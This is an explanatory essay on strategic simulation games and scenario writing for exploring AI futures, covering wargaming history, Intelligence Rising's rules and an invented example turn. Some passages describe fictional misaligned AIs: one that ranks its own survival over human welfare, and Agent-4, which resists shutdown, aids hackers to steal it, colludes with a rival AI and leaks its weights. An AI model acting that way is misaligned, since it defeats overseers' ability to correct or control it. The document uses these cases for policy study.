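# Strategic simulation games for exploring AI futures

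## What is a strategic simulation game, and where does the method come from?

In a strategic simulation game, people take assigned roles in an imagined situation and make decisions that change it and affect one another. Armies have trained officers this way for two centuries, and American diplomats and business schools adopted versions of the method in the 1950s. Since 2017 researchers have also used it to explore what governments and companies might do as artificial intelligence grows more powerful.

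*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by the AI researcher Steven Adler, describes one run, meaning one complete playing of a game by one group. A dozen people sit around a conference table. Adler plays the AI. The two people opposite him play the US President and the President's chief of staff, and the man on his left plays everyone who works on AI safety. Each round lasts 30 minutes and represents a few months, during which the AI grows more capable. Before play starts, Adler rolls dice to learn what the AI values. The result is an AI that is not evil but will choose its own survival over what is right for people if it has to choose between them. Other games also include company bosses. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early AI game with roles for the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the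 Chinese firm Tencent.

### The parts of a game

Most elements of the method were in place by the late 1950s, when the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield was running games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959) gave a practical account of how to build a game.

Organisers begin with a scenario, which describes the world at the start of the game. Bloomfield liked to hide the problem until the last moment, then reveal it through a series of invented press reports that built towards a crisis. The scenario largely determines which roles the game needs. His three-day game at Endicott House in the autumn of 1958 opened with a coup against the government of Poland. He expected the crisis to reach the United Nations, so he needed teams for Africa, Asia and Latin America as well as the Americans, Soviets and Eastern Europeans, ten teams in all.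 Organisers must also tell players whether to do what their government would probably do or what they themselves think best. This choice greatly affects what anyone can conclude from a run.

Play then moves in turns, each representing a set period of game time. An hour at the table can stand for a month, or a group can spend days replaying a single afternoon. Between or during turns, the organisers introduce "injects", which are new information or events that no player caused. At one MIT game, the staff produced a newspaper, the *Weltbild*, every night, so players learned each morning that the situation had changed and their plans no longer fitted it.

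Someone must also decide what the players' actions achieve, which is called adjudication. These decisions can rest on fixed rules, dice, a person's judgement or a mixture. In small games, the facilitator, who leads the run and presents events, usually makes them; larger games have a team of umpires. The game ends with a debrief, in which the teams reveal their strategies and argue about what happened. Bloomfield thought this was perhaps the most valuable part, but he advised against holding it straight after play because people take time to come out of a role. He also had each team write down its goals and expectations before the first move, so that players' memories could be checked against them in the debrief. Avin and colleagues ask players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved their actions, because the facilitator's own view of the world can otherwise be mistaken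 for a finding.

Organisers combine these parts in several formats. A decision game is the shortest. Players receive one situation and have perhaps a few minutes to say what they would do. A tabletop exercise (TTX) is a discussion led by a facilitator and usually lasts a few hours. In a matrix game, a player states an action, its intended effect and the reasons it should work. The other players give reasons why it should not, and the facilitator weighs the arguments, often using a dice roll to settle the outcome. This format suits subjects for which nobody has reliable tables of results. A multi-day wargame has separate teams, often in separate rooms, with umpires passing messages between them. Organisations use these overlapping names loosely. Adler's "crisis simulation", for example, is a tabletop exercise with role-play and dice.

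A long game lets players work through a problem in detail, but only a short one is quick enough to repeat until patterns appear. The most elaborate of the early American political games occupied 13 people almost full-time for a month, and its organisers played it once. By contrast, *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 runs of recent AI exercises.

### Game theory and computer simulation

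Game theory, which has little in common with these games besides the name, is the mathematics of choices whose value to each person depends on what the others choose. Suppose two AI developers can each take care or rush. If both take care, each gets a payoff of 3. If both rush, each gets 2. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Rushing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so two self-interested developers both rush and get 2 each, even though they would each have got 3 if both had taken care. A theorist can work this out without any players, using only the payoffs and the assumption that each developer chooses the option with the higher payoff.

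In a strategic simulation game, nobody has to write down the payoffs, and a player in the role of an AI developer may take actions that a game theorist's payoff table leaves out, such as calling the President or hiring away a rival's staff.

A computer simulation also differs from a game because a program works out consequences from rules that someone wrote beforehand, and it can do so thousands of times. Games sometimes use a computer for part of the adjudication, but people make the main decisions, which makes runs slow and hard to repeat exactly. Harold Guetzkow of Northwestern University, whose work Bloomfield describes, was among those who tried a middle way. He gave his teams numbered units of national resources and avoided any resemblance to real countries, because he wanted results about the structure of international politics that didn't depend on players' ideas of how a Frenchman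 or a Russian behaves. Bloomfield preferred real countries and accepted that the results would be messier.

### From Prussian officers to RAND

The professional wargame began in the Prussian army. In 1824 a lieutenant, Georg von Reisswitz, demonstrated his *Kriegsspiel* ("war game") to a group of generals. Karl von Müffling, chief of the general staff, exclaimed, "This is not a game, it is a school for war!" Within weeks, according to *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019), he had obtained a royal edict that ordered every regiment to have a set and play regularly in winter. Earlier games of the same name were adapted from chess. Reisswitz used detailed maps, elaborate combat rules and, as Heinemann (2024) explains, a team of umpires who controlled what each side knew. Avin and colleagues date Prussian wargaming to the late 18th century, which may include the earlier chess-based games.

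Officers soon learned to exploit the rules to win, and the rulebook took precedence over tactical reality, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*. In 1876 Colonel Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed replacing the charts and tables with umpires who would decide outcomes from their own expertise, as the Hoover Institution summarises his book. Designers of AI games still have to choose between fixed rules, which make runs comparable but give players something to exploit, and free judgement, which can cope with any move but makes the result depend on who is judging.

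Wargames later became routine in German planning. Schuurman (2019) notes that the Germans used them to prepare all their major campaigns in both world wars, though this is better evidence of how routine the games were than of how good their advice was. Between the wars, the games began to include politics. Bloomfield, relying on others' research, reports that German officers in the 1930s played joint games with politicians, businessmen and the propaganda ministry, and that Japanese planners gamed the coming attack on the United States in the summer of 1941.

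The direct ancestor of today's AI games is the "Cold War Game" from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation whose main client at the time was the US Air Force. In the mid-1950s two of its departments built rival versions, which *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs from the archives. The mathematicians designed theirs to test strategies. Their players jointly managed 19 countries, each with a simple five-commodity economy, and could see one another's boards. Under the game's table of nuclear effects, a country hit by a first hydrogen bomb lost half its capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its military strength. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, thought a player should act like "an analogue computer", turning inputs into decisions.

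RAND's social scientists found this absurd and designed a game with almost no fixed rules. Specialists on each region played the governments they studied. They submitted their moves in secret to referees, who could reject an implausible move or leak part of it to the other side. A separate "Nature" committee supplied what would now be called injects, which were events outside any government's control, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of important people. The American team could play whatever strategy it thought best, but the other teams had to act as they predicted their governments would. The group played four times between February 1955 and April 1956, and three senior US diplomats joined the last round.

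Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' game but never in the social scientists' game. In one round of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied them both. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the social scientists' result to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. Realism is a plausible explanation but not the only one, because the games also differed in their players, rules and secrecy, and the record of the mathematicians' game is thin. Still, two teams in one organisation gamed the same conflict and got opposite results, so at least part of the difference must be a design artefact, meaning a result that comes from a game's rules, facilitator or choice of players rather than from the situation it represents.

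One of the RAND organisers of the free-form game took it to MIT, where Bloomfield adopted it, and by 1958 the State Department was looking into using it to train diplomats. RAND's own claims for the games were fairly modest. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) valued them for education, for trying out a strategy before facing the real situation, and for identifying problems that needed more research. Business gaming developed during the same period. The American Management Association used computers to calculate the consequences of managers' decisions, and Harvard, MIT and Carnegie Tech taught with marketing and production games.

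In the 1990s RAND developed another format, "The Day After", in which officials faced a future crisis and then considered what they should do about it in the present. In RAND's current AI series, Day After AGI, participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US President on security, chaired by a simulated National Security Advisor. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Two Moonshots scenario gives a simple example. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company asks for government support because it believes it has already reached AGI.

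### The first AI games

The first known role-play about AI strategy took place in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt, Michael Page and Shahar Avin played out an AI future at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The *Intelligence Rising* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, where Avin worked, records only that the game had three players and "did not end well". Avin went on to develop a game of his own.

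He and his co-authors justify the method by listing five conditions, drawn from earlier writers, that favour role-play: the outcome depends on several parties' interacting decisions, the options are poorly understood, large organisations may have to work together, big changes are likely, and the decision-makers are in conflict. Advanced AI plausibly meets all five. The list shows where role-play might help, but does not establish that its results are right.

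For about two years the game was free-form. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided the outcome. By early 2020 Avin and colleagues had held more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. Play ranged from espionage to founding new religions, but no two runs were similar enough to compare. So the team gave players fixed roles and added rules for research, including a technology tree, which shows which AI advances must come before others. This semi-structured version grew into Intelligence Rising, which the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen since 2022.

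*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately gaming out the public reaction to an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI confirmed that its teams "work through a range of potential scenarios", but this may or may not involve anyone playing an opponent.

### The AI ideas behind the games

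Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and a company's claim to have reached AGI may be open to dispute, which is part of the difficulty in Two Moonshots. Intelligence Rising instead uses the term radically transformative AI (RTAI), which it defines by effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. CSER reserves the term for AI that could bring practically irreversible change, broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and extreme enough to transform the usual measures of human progress or reverse trends that had looked permanent.

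A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend, but it need not be hostile. Adler's character simply ranked its own survival above human welfare. He had to roll dice for its values because he and many other researchers think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as people want.

Developers train their leading models on huge numbers of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity. This computing power, or "compute", is scarce and physical, so a government can tax it, refuse to export it or bomb it. Designers have to decide which shortages to represent, and players fight over whatever the rules make scarce. The early semi-structured game rationed skilled researchers and gave players one die to roll for each unit of "talent" they put into a project.

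Training produces the model's weights, the long list of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model without paying for the research and computing that went into it. A thief still needs chips to run the model, but theft can quickly erase much of a rival's lead. The developer can also lose control of how the model behaves, since the thief can retrain it and remove its safeguards. Some companies publish their weights. Curi notes that people can already download many such "open-weight" models and use them to cause harm, and nobody can recall a file once it has spread.

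All this feeds the idea of a race, in which developers or countries hurry because they fear what happens if a rival gets there first. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* starts from the view that companies are already racing to build AI smarter than humans in every way. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that even some people who think powerful AI can be safe worry that treating its development as a race will itself push companies into dangerous choices. The payoffs for the two developers show how much beliefs matter. With a payoff of 2 each when both rush, rushing was always the better choice. Suppose instead that both developers expect disaster, worth 0 to each, if they both rush. A developer that sees its rival rushing now does better to take care, and get 1, than to rush too. Rushing is still the better choice against a careful rival, so the danger remains, but a developer's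 best move now depends on what it expects the other to do.

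## How does playing a game differ from writing scenarios?

Someone who writes a story about two rival AI developers decides what each expects of the other and how each responds. In a game, two players make those decisions separately, and neither controls the other. Most of the differences between the two methods result from this, including several advantages of writing scenarios.

### Scenario planning

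Scenario planning means writing several plausible futures and testing plans against each. Planners use it where ordinary forecasts do badly. The UK government's *Futures Toolkit* explains that varying an assumption in a forecasting model, such as economic growth, gives high, medium and low results, but the model still assumes the whole system works in a fixed way. Over a long period, the system itself may change.

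The best-known way to write scenarios uses a two-by-two grid. Planners list the forces that could shape the future and rank them by importance and uncertainty. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty* calls the highest-ranked forces "critical uncertainties", and two of these become the axes of the grid. For example, a ministry preparing for AI might pick the speed of progress and the number of leading developers. Combining these gives four possible worlds, such as fast progress with one leading developer. The planners describe each world, name it and work out what it would mean for them. The worksheet in the UK government's *Scenarios* sets aside 45 to 60 minutes just for developing the axes.

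The last step is to test plans. A plan for the ministry's own staff to examine every leading model before release could work in both slow worlds, become difficult in the fast world with one leader and fail in the fast world with many. The ministry might look for a plan that works tolerably well in all four, or keep the original plan and watch for signs that progress is speeding up. The UK government went further in its Net Zero Society project. It wrote stories of how society might change by 2050, modelled the energy system for each and used the results to help test policies.

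The classic case of scenario planning is the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. Strategists such as Herman Kahn at RAND had pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s, according to the literature review in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). At Shell, Pierre Wack helped make it a regular practice. In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack recalled that forecasts had worked reasonably well for planning in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that errors later became more frequent and occasionally enormous. According to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, it became clear that the Gulf states would soon have the most influence over oil supply. The price of oil would then depend on those governments' political choices as well as on reserves and drilling. Shell's senior executives had oil-price scenarios by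 mid-1971, two years before the 1973 oil crisis.

Wack wanted to change managers' mental models, his term for the pictures of the world they use to make decisions. Harvard Business Review (2013) also notes that Shell's method "has never really been about predicting the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit scenario planning with helping Shell come through the crisis much better than its competitors. Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* reports that scholars dispute this. The case would be weak evidence anyway, because it concerns one company in one crisis and nobody knows how the same managers would have done without the scenarios.

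### Written scenarios about AI

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a single detailed story that splits into two endings. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has built a misaligned AI called Agent-4. In the Slowdown ending, the company discovers the misalignment and shuts Agent-4 down. In the Race ending, the company continues and humanity loses control.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant with two main changes. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The writers extrapolated from these changes to a story in which Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, allies itself with the leading Chinese AI and later leaks its own weights so that any government with enough computing power can run it. They kept the original dates because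 changing too much at once would have made the comparison hard to interpret. But they also made smaller changes, such as a more competent US government, so a reader cannot attribute every difference to the two main ones.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a broader one-day exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The participants, about 30 in all, included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes how the scenarios were built from three uncertainties. AI capabilities in 2030 could be at any of five levels, from a stall to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which vastly exceeds human ability. People might or might not be able to control the systems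 reliably. There could be many developers at the frontier, a few close rivals or a single leader. The organisers drew five scenarios from the 30 possible combinations.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI little better than today's, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced AI, short of AGI and mostly controllable | People gradually lose their influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
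| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable ASIs | Very fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable ASI | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that ASI serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable ASIs | A threat to humanity's existence | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building it |

The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They skipped AGI because they expected it to lead to ASI almost at once. They thought humans were highly unlikely to be able to control ASI, but they included controllable ASI because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

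Comparing the scenarios shows which policies help in more than one of them. Better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons help in both AI Stall and Precarious Precipice. Faster adoption of AI is good policy in AI Stall, but in Precarious Precipice a country that adopts too little falls behind its rivals, and one that adopts too much may become dependent on systems that fail. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that perhaps no country can keep to a sensible middle course unless its competitors accept similar limits. Whether they would depends on what they want and fear, which the scenario does not specify.

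### What changes when other people choose

Edward Parson, an environmental policy researcher then at Harvard, called this kind of ignorance "strategic uncertainty". His example in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (Parson, 1996) is an American carbon tax, whose consequences depend partly on how the oil-exporting countries in OPEC respond. He thought the usual sources of advice handled such questions badly. Computer modellers tended to assume an answer, for instance that every country cuts its emissions by 20%. Expert panels reporting to governments were reluctant to speculate about what those governments would do, for fear of offending someone present.

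Parson noted that people usually define a game by some combination of three features: rules guide the players' choices, the outcome results from decisions people make separately, and each team decides without knowing what the others are planning. A written scenario can describe such a situation, but one author, or a team that has agreed on a story, chooses everyone's moves.

In a game, each player's opponents choose their own responses. A scenario writer who has the United States adopt a carbon tax also decides how OPEC responds, and may choose a response that suits the story. Someone playing OPEC has reasons to look for the most damaging response. This matters even when the players aren't enemies. In 1990 a British health authority simulated a reform that would make some public bodies buy care from hospitals. The players buying care had tight budgets, so they pressed the hospitals to lower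 the quality of care. The organisers had not foreseen that buyers and hospitals would need to agree on measures of quality before the reform began.

Moves in a game can also be hidden and simultaneous. In the AI Futures Project's variant, readers know that Agent-4 helped the Chinese hackers and that Washington doesn't know this. The writers decide how long Washington stays ignorant. In a game, the person playing the President might see only an intelligence report and has to act at the same time as the other teams, so they could act on a mistaken belief that nobody wrote into the story.

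Hidden plans make it harder to convince others of one's intentions. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed this in a 1987 essay on war games, which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes. His example was the 1962 American naval blockade of Cuba. President Kennedy believed that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would ignore words and needed to see action. In the debrief after a game, a player can find out whether a rival understood a move as intended, at least if the rival is candid.

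Players also have less time than writers. A writer can set a draft aside, ask for comments and revise it, but players have to commit before they have finished thinking, which is more like a crisis than ordinary policymaking. Games about slow problems are harder to design. Parson recommended games for climate change, but warned that each turn would have to cover so many years that play could feel arbitrary. Designers and players may also be tempted to let a miraculous invention solve the problem.

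Finally, early choices in a game limit later ones. A writer who dislikes where the story has gone can go back and change the beginning, but a player who has broken a promise or published a model's weights has to carry on from there, against opponents who remember what happened.

### What would never occur to one person

Schelling thought games hold people's attention and let officials try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously. Someone playing a foreign leader can also criticise their own government's policies without much risk. But he thought these advantages did not prove that games could produce insights beyond the reach of ordinary analysis. His argument that they could was what he called an impossibility theorem: a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

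A person can list only what occurs to them. More effort makes the list longer, but it still omits whatever they cannot think of. Another person, with different knowledge and a different aim, may think of it at once. Schelling had defended crisis games before the 1987 essay, in drafts that he, Robert Levine and William Jones circulated within RAND in 1964. According to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he felt the issues were still relevant.

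Parson takes an example from Schelling's 1964 contribution. During a game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, a military planner realised that Tehran held ten times as much usable jet fuel as anyone had thought, because the city's households cooked with kerosene, which could serve as a substitute.

The theorem is true of one person, but it does not show that the remedy has to be a game. A colleague who knew about Iranian kitchens could have mentioned the kerosene in a meeting, and a writer can show a draft to critics. The case for a game depends on whether having a role and an opponent makes people search harder or in different places. Parson believed it does, and argued that games give better insight into how others might act than speculation does, even speculation by the same people. That is plausible, but his examples have no comparison group that only talked.

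A game can still be limited by one person's imagination if the designer allows only certain moves. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) compared the results of RAND military planning games with later events. The main reasons for the differences included players having too few choices and unforeseen changes in policy and technology. An opponent's unwelcome ideas are also of little use if the organisers can overrule them. Parson cites research that the Japanese navy rigged its war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942 and used them to mislead senior commanders into approving the operation.

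Parson's chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?" (1996) sorts the uses of games by how well they work, according to the summary in A Horse of Peas' *Parson* (2007). He considered complex games unsuitable for most experiments because organisers can rarely repeat them under controlled conditions. He also doubted that they could teach decision-makers the essentials of a policy problem, since the designers would have to know those essentials better than the decision-makers did. He thought games were most useful for prompting new ideas. He also thought they could bring together scientific, political and economic knowledge about a problem, although few people had tried this.

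Players need to be able to criticise the game itself for new ideas to emerge. Parson describes participants as both investigators and objects of study. The exercise becomes a psychology experiment if they are only studied, and a committee if they only investigate. He relied on a long debrief to catch biased design and hasty conclusions.

### Forty-three million paths

Playing a game and writing scenarios each cover only a small share of possible futures. Suppose four teams play for four turns, and in each turn every team chooses to cooperate, compete or sabotage. There are 3^4 = 81 possible combinations of choices per turn, and so 81^4 = 43,046,721 possible paths through the game.

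Four written scenarios describe four of those paths, or about one in 11 million. Each run of the game samples one path. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which took almost 200 hours to play. The game described here is much simpler, but 43 runs of it would still cover at most one path in a million.

Irreversible choices reduce the number of possible paths. Suppose any act of sabotage starts a war that ends the game. Of the 81 combinations in a turn, 2^4 = 16 contain no sabotage, and the other 65 end the game. The games that stop after one, two or three turns and those that reach the fourth total 65 + 1,040 + 16,640 + 331,776 = 349,521 paths. That is less than 1% of the original total, but still far more than anyone could write or play.

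These counts overstate the problem in one respect, because many of the paths barely differ and others are absurd. A good writer picks four that differ in ways that matter to the plan being tested, while players choose moves that make sense to them in their roles. Neither the writer nor the players draw paths at random, so neither method yields probabilities by itself.

A set of written scenarios doesn't show how likely each one is. Drawing a two-by-two grid of possible worlds doesn't make each world 25% likely. The CIGI organisers deliberately favoured extreme futures, so we can't infer how likely superintelligence is from its presence in three of their five scenarios. The AI Futures Project explains that the year in *AI 2027* was its modal year for the arrival of superhuman AI, meaning the single most likely year, and not its median, the point with equal chances of an earlier or a later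 arrival. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think superhuman AI would probably arrive after 2030.

People tend to count the outcomes of games. If eight of ten runs end in a treaty, a standard 95% confidence interval for the treaty rate is about 44% to 97%, even if the runs are independent. More runs would narrow the interval, but they would still only estimate how often people like these players agree to treaties under these rules and this facilitator. Treating that rate as the chance of a real treaty requires a separate argument that the game behaves like the world in the ways that matter.

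*Beyond the Black Box* (1987), a thesis on strategic war games, proposes studying them as "synthetic history", the way historians study real events. A historian can use a single case to explain why one decision led to another without claiming that it had to. Parson was wary of how vivid a single game can feel, because it is a tiny sample of a complicated process and people who have played it tend to trust its lessons too much.

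### What writing does better

Written scenarios usually take less effort than games. One person can write a scenario and thousands can read it whenever they like, whereas every run of a game needs a new group in the same place or on the same call. The AI Futures Project expects its 6,000-word variant to take 20 to 40 minutes to read. But careful scenarios can take months to produce. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on its set, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from August 2024 to April 2025.

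That project also shows how closely readers can inspect a written method. Its researchers began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, they discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. They published their definitions and examples of discarded combinations, so anyone can look for mistakes.

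Readers can find at least one mistaken assumption in the researchers' work. Without an international agreement, the researchers ruled out any world in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, because they saw these conditions as incompatible. But both would be true if the front-runner were Chinese. A game facilitator who made the same assumption during a run might leave no record of it.

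Writers can also compare scenarios by changing one assumption and holding the others steady. This is rarely possible in a game. Two groups given the same opening may do different things because one includes a cautious former diplomat and the other an impatient executive. A finished scenario depends on who wrote it, but it stays the same whoever reads it. FoAM warns that two-by-two grids tend to produce exaggerated versions of the present.

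Scenario writers can also overestimate how sensibly other people will act. The Centre for Future Generations discarded worlds in which the United States and China enter an AI arms race before AI can greatly speed up AI research, because it thought governments would not yet see enough at stake. In a game, two players who distrusted each other might start that race anyway.

### Using both

Because the methods fail in different ways, organisers often combine them by using a written scenario as a game's starting point. Bloomfield's 1958 game started from an invented coup in Poland, and the AI Futures Project has built a tabletop exercise on *AI 2027*. The CIGI scenarios could also be used this way. A game might start in the Precarious Precipice scenario, with teams for the United States, China, a leading AI company and a smaller country such as Canada. The organisers would not need to settle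 in advance whether governments will limit their use of AI, because the players would have to propose limits, decide whether to believe one another and deal with the consequences.

Runs can in turn suggest new scenarios. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams in Intelligence Rising often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, which produced several winners. A planner who had only considered who would win the race might add a scenario with several winners, much like CIGI's Hypercompetition. The planner should first ask why the teams finished together. Widespread theft of AI secrets could also happen in reality, but if a rule made catching up easy, the result is an artefact of the game's design.

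Some discoveries made in a game are easier to check than others. Once a player has thought of Tehran's kerosene, an analyst can look up how much the city stores without relying on the game. A discovery about how a government would behave cannot be looked up this way. Writing it into a scenario lets others see and challenge the assumption, but does not make it more likely to be true.

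## How does a game about the future of AI work, turn by turn?

Telling a discovery from an artefact of a game's design requires knowing the rules, and games about AI have very different ones. In Intelligence Rising, four teams compete for power and technology. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, about a dozen people improvise while AI improves on a set timetable. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, all the players advise the same President about a crisis that the organisers wrote in advance, and nobody plays an opponent.

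### How Intelligence Rising got its rules

In the free-form years, Avin and colleagues ran games of four to eight turns, each standing for one or two years. Players negotiated, submitted private actions, announced public ones and then heard from the facilitator how the world had changed. The organisers wanted realism but didn't want everyone to play safe, so they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This advice is realistic because some unlikely choices are to be expected over a whole game. If a run contains 20 independent decisions, and the real actor would make the obvious choice 90% of the time in each, the probability that all 20 go the obvious way is 0.9^20, or about 12%. On average, two would go the other way.

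In one free-form game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment stood at 17.1%, though a universal basic income kept most people content. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. Someone had developed AGI, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. The facilitator decided how fast technology advanced and what the players' actions achieved, so the same moves could have led to a different outcome with another facilitator.

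The team built the first structured version of the game at a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Eight players worked in pairs. The American and Chinese governments each had a president and a defence chief, and Alphabet and Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of research. Players received sheets describing their character and organisation, which helped because many had some idea of what a US President can do but little of what the head of an AI laboratory can do. A score called "world chaos" recorded the damage AI did to global stability and accounted for the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality and climate change.

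During the pandemic, the team moved the game online, simplified the technology tree, wrote down how teams win and lose, and added "concerns", which are harmful side effects of AI products that players can try to reduce. When in-person games resumed in 2022, players kept using the online materials on laptops and phones. CSER now counts five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game, so people who have played Intelligence Rising may have played by different rules.

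### What each team can do

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for Intelligence Rising players, gives the basic rules. Each team has a hard power score for military action and a soft power score for shaping opinion, attracting researchers and influencing laws. Teams use cyber power to hack other teams or defend themselves, and their budgets to pay for researchers and raise their other scores.

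Every turn, a team takes two policy actions and assigns all its AI researchers, or "talent", to projects. Policy actions can be almost anything, from a treaty offer to a military strike. The limit makes attention scarce, so a President who uses both actions on a trade dispute has none left for AI safety. Teams commit to their choices without knowing the others', and the facilitator then resolves everything together. At least one action must be public, but a team can keep the other secret and can hide its research too.

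Research follows the technology tree, which has four levels and two "lanes". One lane covers AI that handles language and builds models of the world. The other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. The top level has two kinds of radically transformative AI. One is "AGI", which in the game means a single system that pursues goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services, the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised systems that together could do what an AGI could.

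The lower levels offer smaller rewards. Developing a General Language Model gives a team one point of talent. The team can then build a product called Prompt Continuation, which adds one point of budget, or a capability called Automated Propaganda, which adds one point of soft power. Researchers who work on these aren't working on the next level, so each turn a team has to weigh money and influence now against a better position in the race.

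Players roll one six-sided die for each point of talent on a project, and under the briefing's rules a 5 or 6 is a success. If one success is enough, a project with *n* dice succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)^*n*, which is 33% for one die, 56% for two, 70% for three and 80% for four. A team that puts three points of talent into one project therefore has a 70% chance of getting that technology. If it spreads them over three projects, each has a 33% chance, and the team gets one success on average. Spreading produces more technology overall, but a team that badly needs one particular advance has a better chance of getting it by concentrating its talent.

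A team wins by safely developing either kind of transformative AI, or by raising one of its scores three points above the next highest and keeping the lead for a full turn. Rivals can use that turn to reduce the lead, which encourages them to join forces against whoever is ahead. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if a team develops transformative AI without enough safety measures.

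When a team develops transformative AI, the facilitator has to determine whether it is safe. Rolling dice would represent real uncertainty about the technology, but it could teach players the wrong lesson. If a team's precautions leave a one-in-six chance of disaster, then on average one in six equally careful groups will see a catastrophe, and its players may leave believing they made a mistake that the others avoided. The debrief should therefore cover the odds the players accepted as well as the result of the roll.

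The facilitator still has wide discretion. If the United States nationalises Alphabet, for example, someone has to decide whether Alphabet's players now take orders from the President. The three facilitators whose games Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse differed somewhat on nationalisation and on how to judge the safety of advanced AI. They shared their experiences with each other, which may have made their rulings more consistent but also means they are not independent sources of evidence.

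The designers also built the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns that governments then have to deal with, unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. This may well be realistic, but when governments in the game fall behind the companies, the outcome partly reflects the designers' assumption.

In 2023 the team added a policy tree, a set of ready-made policies based on research into governing the most advanced AI. The tree could help players who know little about regulation, but it could also draw their attention away from ideas that aren't on it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave these newer games out of their analysis, so their conclusions come from a version in which players had to think of policies themselves.

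### An invented turn

The following example turn follows the published rules where they exist, but the rest is invented, including the scores and the facilitator's rulings. It is the second turn of the game, and global stability is 7. Alphabet developed the General Language Model in the first turn, and no other team has it. After ten minutes of negotiation, the teams hand in their choices.

| Team | Public action | Other action | Research |
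|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Makes companies report large AI projects | Secretly strengthens Alphabet's computer security | 2 dice on reinforcement learning |
| China | Pays for more university places in AI | Secretly tries to copy Alphabet's General Language Model | 2 dice on reinforcement learning |
| Alphabet | Signs a safety-testing pledge with Tencent | Secretly tries to hire Tencent's best researcher | 3 dice on the next language technology, 1 on Prompt Continuation |
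| Tencent | Signs the pledge with Alphabet | Publicly asks the Chinese government for money | 3 dice on the General Language Model |

The facilitator begins with research. Neither government rolls a 5 or 6, so their projects fail. Alphabet rolls 2, 3 and 4 for the next language technology and also fails, but it rolls a 6 on its single die for Prompt Continuation and gains a point of budget. Tencent rolls 1, 5 and 5, which gives it its own General Language Model and an extra point of talent.

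The facilitator lets the reporting rule, the university places and the pledge take effect without a roll. China's players like Tencent's request and give the company a point of budget. Alphabet's attempt to hire the researcher requires a roll of two dice, which come up 1 and 4. The facilitator decides that the researcher turned down the offer and told her boss, so Tencent's players receive a private note about it.

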